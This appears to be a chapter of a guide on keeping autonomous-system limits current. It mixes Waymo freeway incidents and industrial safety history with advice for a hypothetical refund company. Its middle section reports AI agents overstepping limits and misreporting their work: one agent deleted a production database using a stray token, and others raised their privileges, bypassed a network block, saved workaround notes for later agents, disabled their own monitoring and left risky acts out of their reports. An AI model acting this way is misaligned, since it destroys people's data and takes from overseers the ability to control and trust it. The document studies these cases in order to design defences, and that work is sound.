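Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, spent much of 2026 trying to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars deal with closures |
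| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, changed the software, and began to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide |

The first two rows come from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The count in the last row comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo says none of those 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

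The filing gives two causes. In some cases the software did not recognise the construction zone, which is a perception failure. In others it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so following one safety rule led the car to break another. Designers who test each rule separately may never find such a conflict.

The June software addressed both causes, but the incidents came back. The software may still have helped, because the fleet was larger by autumn and the published figures don't include how many miles the cars drove on freeways. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that is an average over all roads, and the cars could still do badly in a particular condition.

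California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways after two incidents. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

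In effect, the regulator narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are meant to work. The domain had included freeways without closed lanes, so a car had to recognise every closure to stay inside it. It now excludes all freeways, which a car can identify from a map. This limit is cruder and will lengthen some passengers' trips, but it doesn't depend on the cars' ability to recognise closures, which failed. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their domain.

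Conditions can also change within minutes, much faster than a regulator can act. Under California's updated rules, local officials will be able to close areas to driverless cars electronically during emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The refund company needs a similar control, such as a switch that lets staff suspend refunds on one product while they investigate a recall or a scam.

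### Authority that is too broad

In late April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy separate from the live system. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), a credential didn't match, so the agent looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one command to the company's cloud provider.

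The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the command took nine seconds and also deleted the backups stored with the database. When asked, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, so it had broken them despite having them in its context. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours. The provider's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), but a company can't count on such help.

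Most of this comes from Crane, who blames both vendors, but the mechanism is clear enough. Nobody had decided to let this agent delete live data. It gained that ability when somebody left a token in a file it could read, and no one reviews a stray file as a change to an agent's permissions. In practice, an agent's permissions include everything allowed by any credential it can reach. The remedies are tokens that each permit one kind of operation and soon expire, and backups that can't be deleted with the same token as the live data.

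This kind of improvising is common. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a page that no longer exists, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent took or planned an action that the researchers rated medium or high risk, and agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. The researchers found only one such action in 406 successful runs without errors.

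The 65% includes some acts that are much more serious than others. Many agents searched far too widely for a missing file or drafted an email to a stranger asking for it, which is more a nuisance than a danger. The 144 runs in which agents using GPT-5 encountered a file they had no permission to read matter most for operating limits. The researchers recorded 66 cases of an agent raising its own privileges and 13 of an agent changing access controls, though some of these got no further than a plan or an attempt. In one of the two tasks involved, the computer gave out administrator rights without a password, so the agent could lift the limit itself.

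In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8, an agent looking for a file that had never existed ran into a network block, noted it and stopped. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then made it continue. It got around the block and saved instructions for the workaround in a memory that later agents would read. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions.

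Jha and colleagues gave most of the agent programs full access to files and commands, arguing that many people run them this way. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented many of these acts. A better model might not have prevented them, since five of the 13 kinds of behaviour became more common in newer and larger OpenAI models, perhaps because those models are better at finding a way round an obstacle. Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as runs without, so a long run is a warning sign, but ending every long run lost a lot of useful work.

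In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring during tasks, and that one agent later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An agent must not be able to edit its own limits, including the rules, the program that applies them, the records that program reads, any credential that allows changes to these, and the notes that one agent leaves for the next. Coding agents now write much of the software at some companies, possibly including the monitor. An agent can draft a rule change, but a person has to put it into force from an account that the agent's credentials can't access.

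### Exceptions that add up

People loosen limits too, usually for good reasons. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had found hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the manager responsible then waived it for one flight after another. Each safe return made the next waiver look more reasonable, although the seals had not improved.

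At the refund company, the same thing could happen in three steps. Before the holidays, customers complain about blocked refunds, so a manager raises the hourly cap from $4,500 to $6,000. The payment account runs out one Saturday, so someone sets it to refill automatically. In the new year, the company cuts its night shift, and staff now need three hours to stop a fault instead of two. The most that one fault could cost was

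($4,500 × 2 hours) + $1,000 = $10,000

and is now

($6,000 × 3 hours) + $1,000 = $19,000

The automatic refill also means that nothing else will stop the spending if the cap fails. No one approved a loss of $19,000, and the person who cut the night shift may not have known that a spending limit depended on that shift.

An exception with an end date does less damage, because somebody has to ask for it again. Repeated overrides of the same rule can mean that staff have stopped reading the prompts or that the rule is wrong. If the rule is wrong, rewriting it openly is safer than continuing to make exceptions.

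### Signs that a limit has gone stale

| Sign | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| The monitor's refund total differs from the bank's | The monitor's facts are wrong |
| Staff correct more mistakes of one particular kind | The agent is meeting new conditions |
| The logs contain a tool, account or network address that nobody listed | The agent's authority has grown |
| Exceptions outlive their end dates | People have loosened the rules |
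| Denials stop altogether | The monitor may no longer be checking anything |

A log with no denials may mean that no forbidden refunds were requested, or that the monitor has failed. A company can tell which by having a program request a forbidden refund on a test account every hour. If the refund goes through, or if no denial appears in the log, the monitor has failed. Process plants test their automatic shutdown systems for hidden faults for the same reason.

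### Management of change

Process plant operators learned to control changes to their equipment partly from a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England. Engineers at the plant had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe to keep production going. Nobody had properly calculated whether the pipe could take the load. The pipe gave way after about two months, and the explosion killed 28 people.

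US plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals must follow a written procedure called management of change. Before altering equipment, chemicals or operating methods, a plant must record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The plant must also inform and train affected workers before the changed equipment starts up. The only exemption is a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for another of the same specification.

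The exemption for replacements in kind causes problems with AI agents, because nobody has a specification of a model's behaviour that would show two versions to be equivalent. Developers often treat a new version as a replacement in kind anyway, because it fits the same software and costs about the same. The company should treat a new model, a revised prompt, a new tool, a new payment provider or a new staff rota as a change. It should also have its supplier fix the model version, so that the model can't change while its name stays the same.

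A useful record lists each limit's value together with the assumptions behind it. If the entry for the hourly cap includes "staff stop a fault within two hours", anyone planning to cut the night shift can search the record for "staff" and find the cap that depends on that response time.

### Inspection and re-posting

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, so a company also needs inspections. US federal rules require routine inspections of most bridges at least every 24 months, and at least every 12 for those in serious condition. If an inspector finds a change that affects strength, such as heavy corrosion, engineers have three months to recalculate the load rating. If the new rating means the bridge needs a weight limit, the limit must be posted within 30 days.

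The refund company can use findings to set new limits in the same way. If staff now take three hours to respond to a staged fault, the cap has to fall to $3,000 an hour ($9,000 / 3), and somebody should be responsible for changing it that day.

Inspection intervals that work for steel don't suit AI agents. Steel corrodes over years, so an inspector who comes every two years will usually see the corrosion in time. An agent's surroundings can change in an afternoon, when a supplier updates an interface or someone connects a tool. Scheduled inspections of an agent therefore serve only to catch changes that the change procedure missed.

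### Versioned rules and old traces

Each version of the rules needs a number, an author, a reason and, for exceptions, an end date. If a new version causes trouble, staff can go back to the previous one, but they should first check why it was replaced, because going back may restore a flaw that the new version fixed. For stateless rules, a solver like Cedar's can list everything the new version allows that the old one did not, and the company can require a second person to approve anything on that list. Stricter rules should be checked too, because they can harm customers by blocking valid claims.

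Before a new rule takes effect, the company can test it on old traces. Suppose it wants to deny refunds requested more than 90 days after purchase. Last month the agent paid 12,000 refunds, and the new rule would have denied 240 of them. Staff read those 240 cases and find 15 that look like fraud and 225 from customers whose goods had broken under guarantee. The company rewrites the rule to send all requests made after 90 days to a person, about eight a day.

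The replay has to use the state as it was at the time. If it uses today's records, which show that Maya's coat has already been refunded, it will deny the refund that created that record. The monitor must save the facts behind each decision. Old traces also omit actions that earlier rules discouraged the agent from trying, so the next step is to run in log-only mode on live requests for a period.

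### Re-testing after a model update

Updates can introduce faults. Waymo's school bus recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*) covers only software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found the event by monitoring its cars on the road.

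After a model update, the refund company doesn't have to recalculate its hourly cap, because it set the cap by assuming that every payment during a fault is wrong. But it needs to remeasure everything that depends on how the model behaves: how many tasks it completes, how often the rules block it, what it does after a denial, and, if the model judge has changed too, how many harmful requests the judge lets through. The old attacks are worth repeating, but a new model may also find ways around the rules that the old one never tried.

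The company can then give the new model a small share of customers and a separate cap of $500 an hour. If staff respond to a fault in the new model within two hours, and one payment of up to $1,000 is in progress, the fault would cost at most $2,000. If the new model does well for a few weeks, staff can move more customers to it and raise its cap in stages, lowering the old model's cap by the same amount each time.

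### Logs that allow reconstruction

After an accident, investigators need to work out what information the monitor had and why it decided as it did. The log should therefore contain each call and its result, the facts the monitor read and their sources, the versions of the rules and the model, and the name of anyone who approved or overrode the decision. It should also record what happened next, since an approved payment may still have failed.

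The monitor has to write the entries in this log itself, because the agent's own account can't replace them. The agents that Jha and colleagues tested left out about half of their risky acts. People leave things out too, as the Lion Air crew did.

A company can check whether its log is good enough before relying on it. Once a month, someone who wasn't involved picks 20 past decisions and works each one out again from the log alone. If the answer differs from what the monitor did, or a fact is missing, the company has found a gap while the people who could explain it still remember the case.
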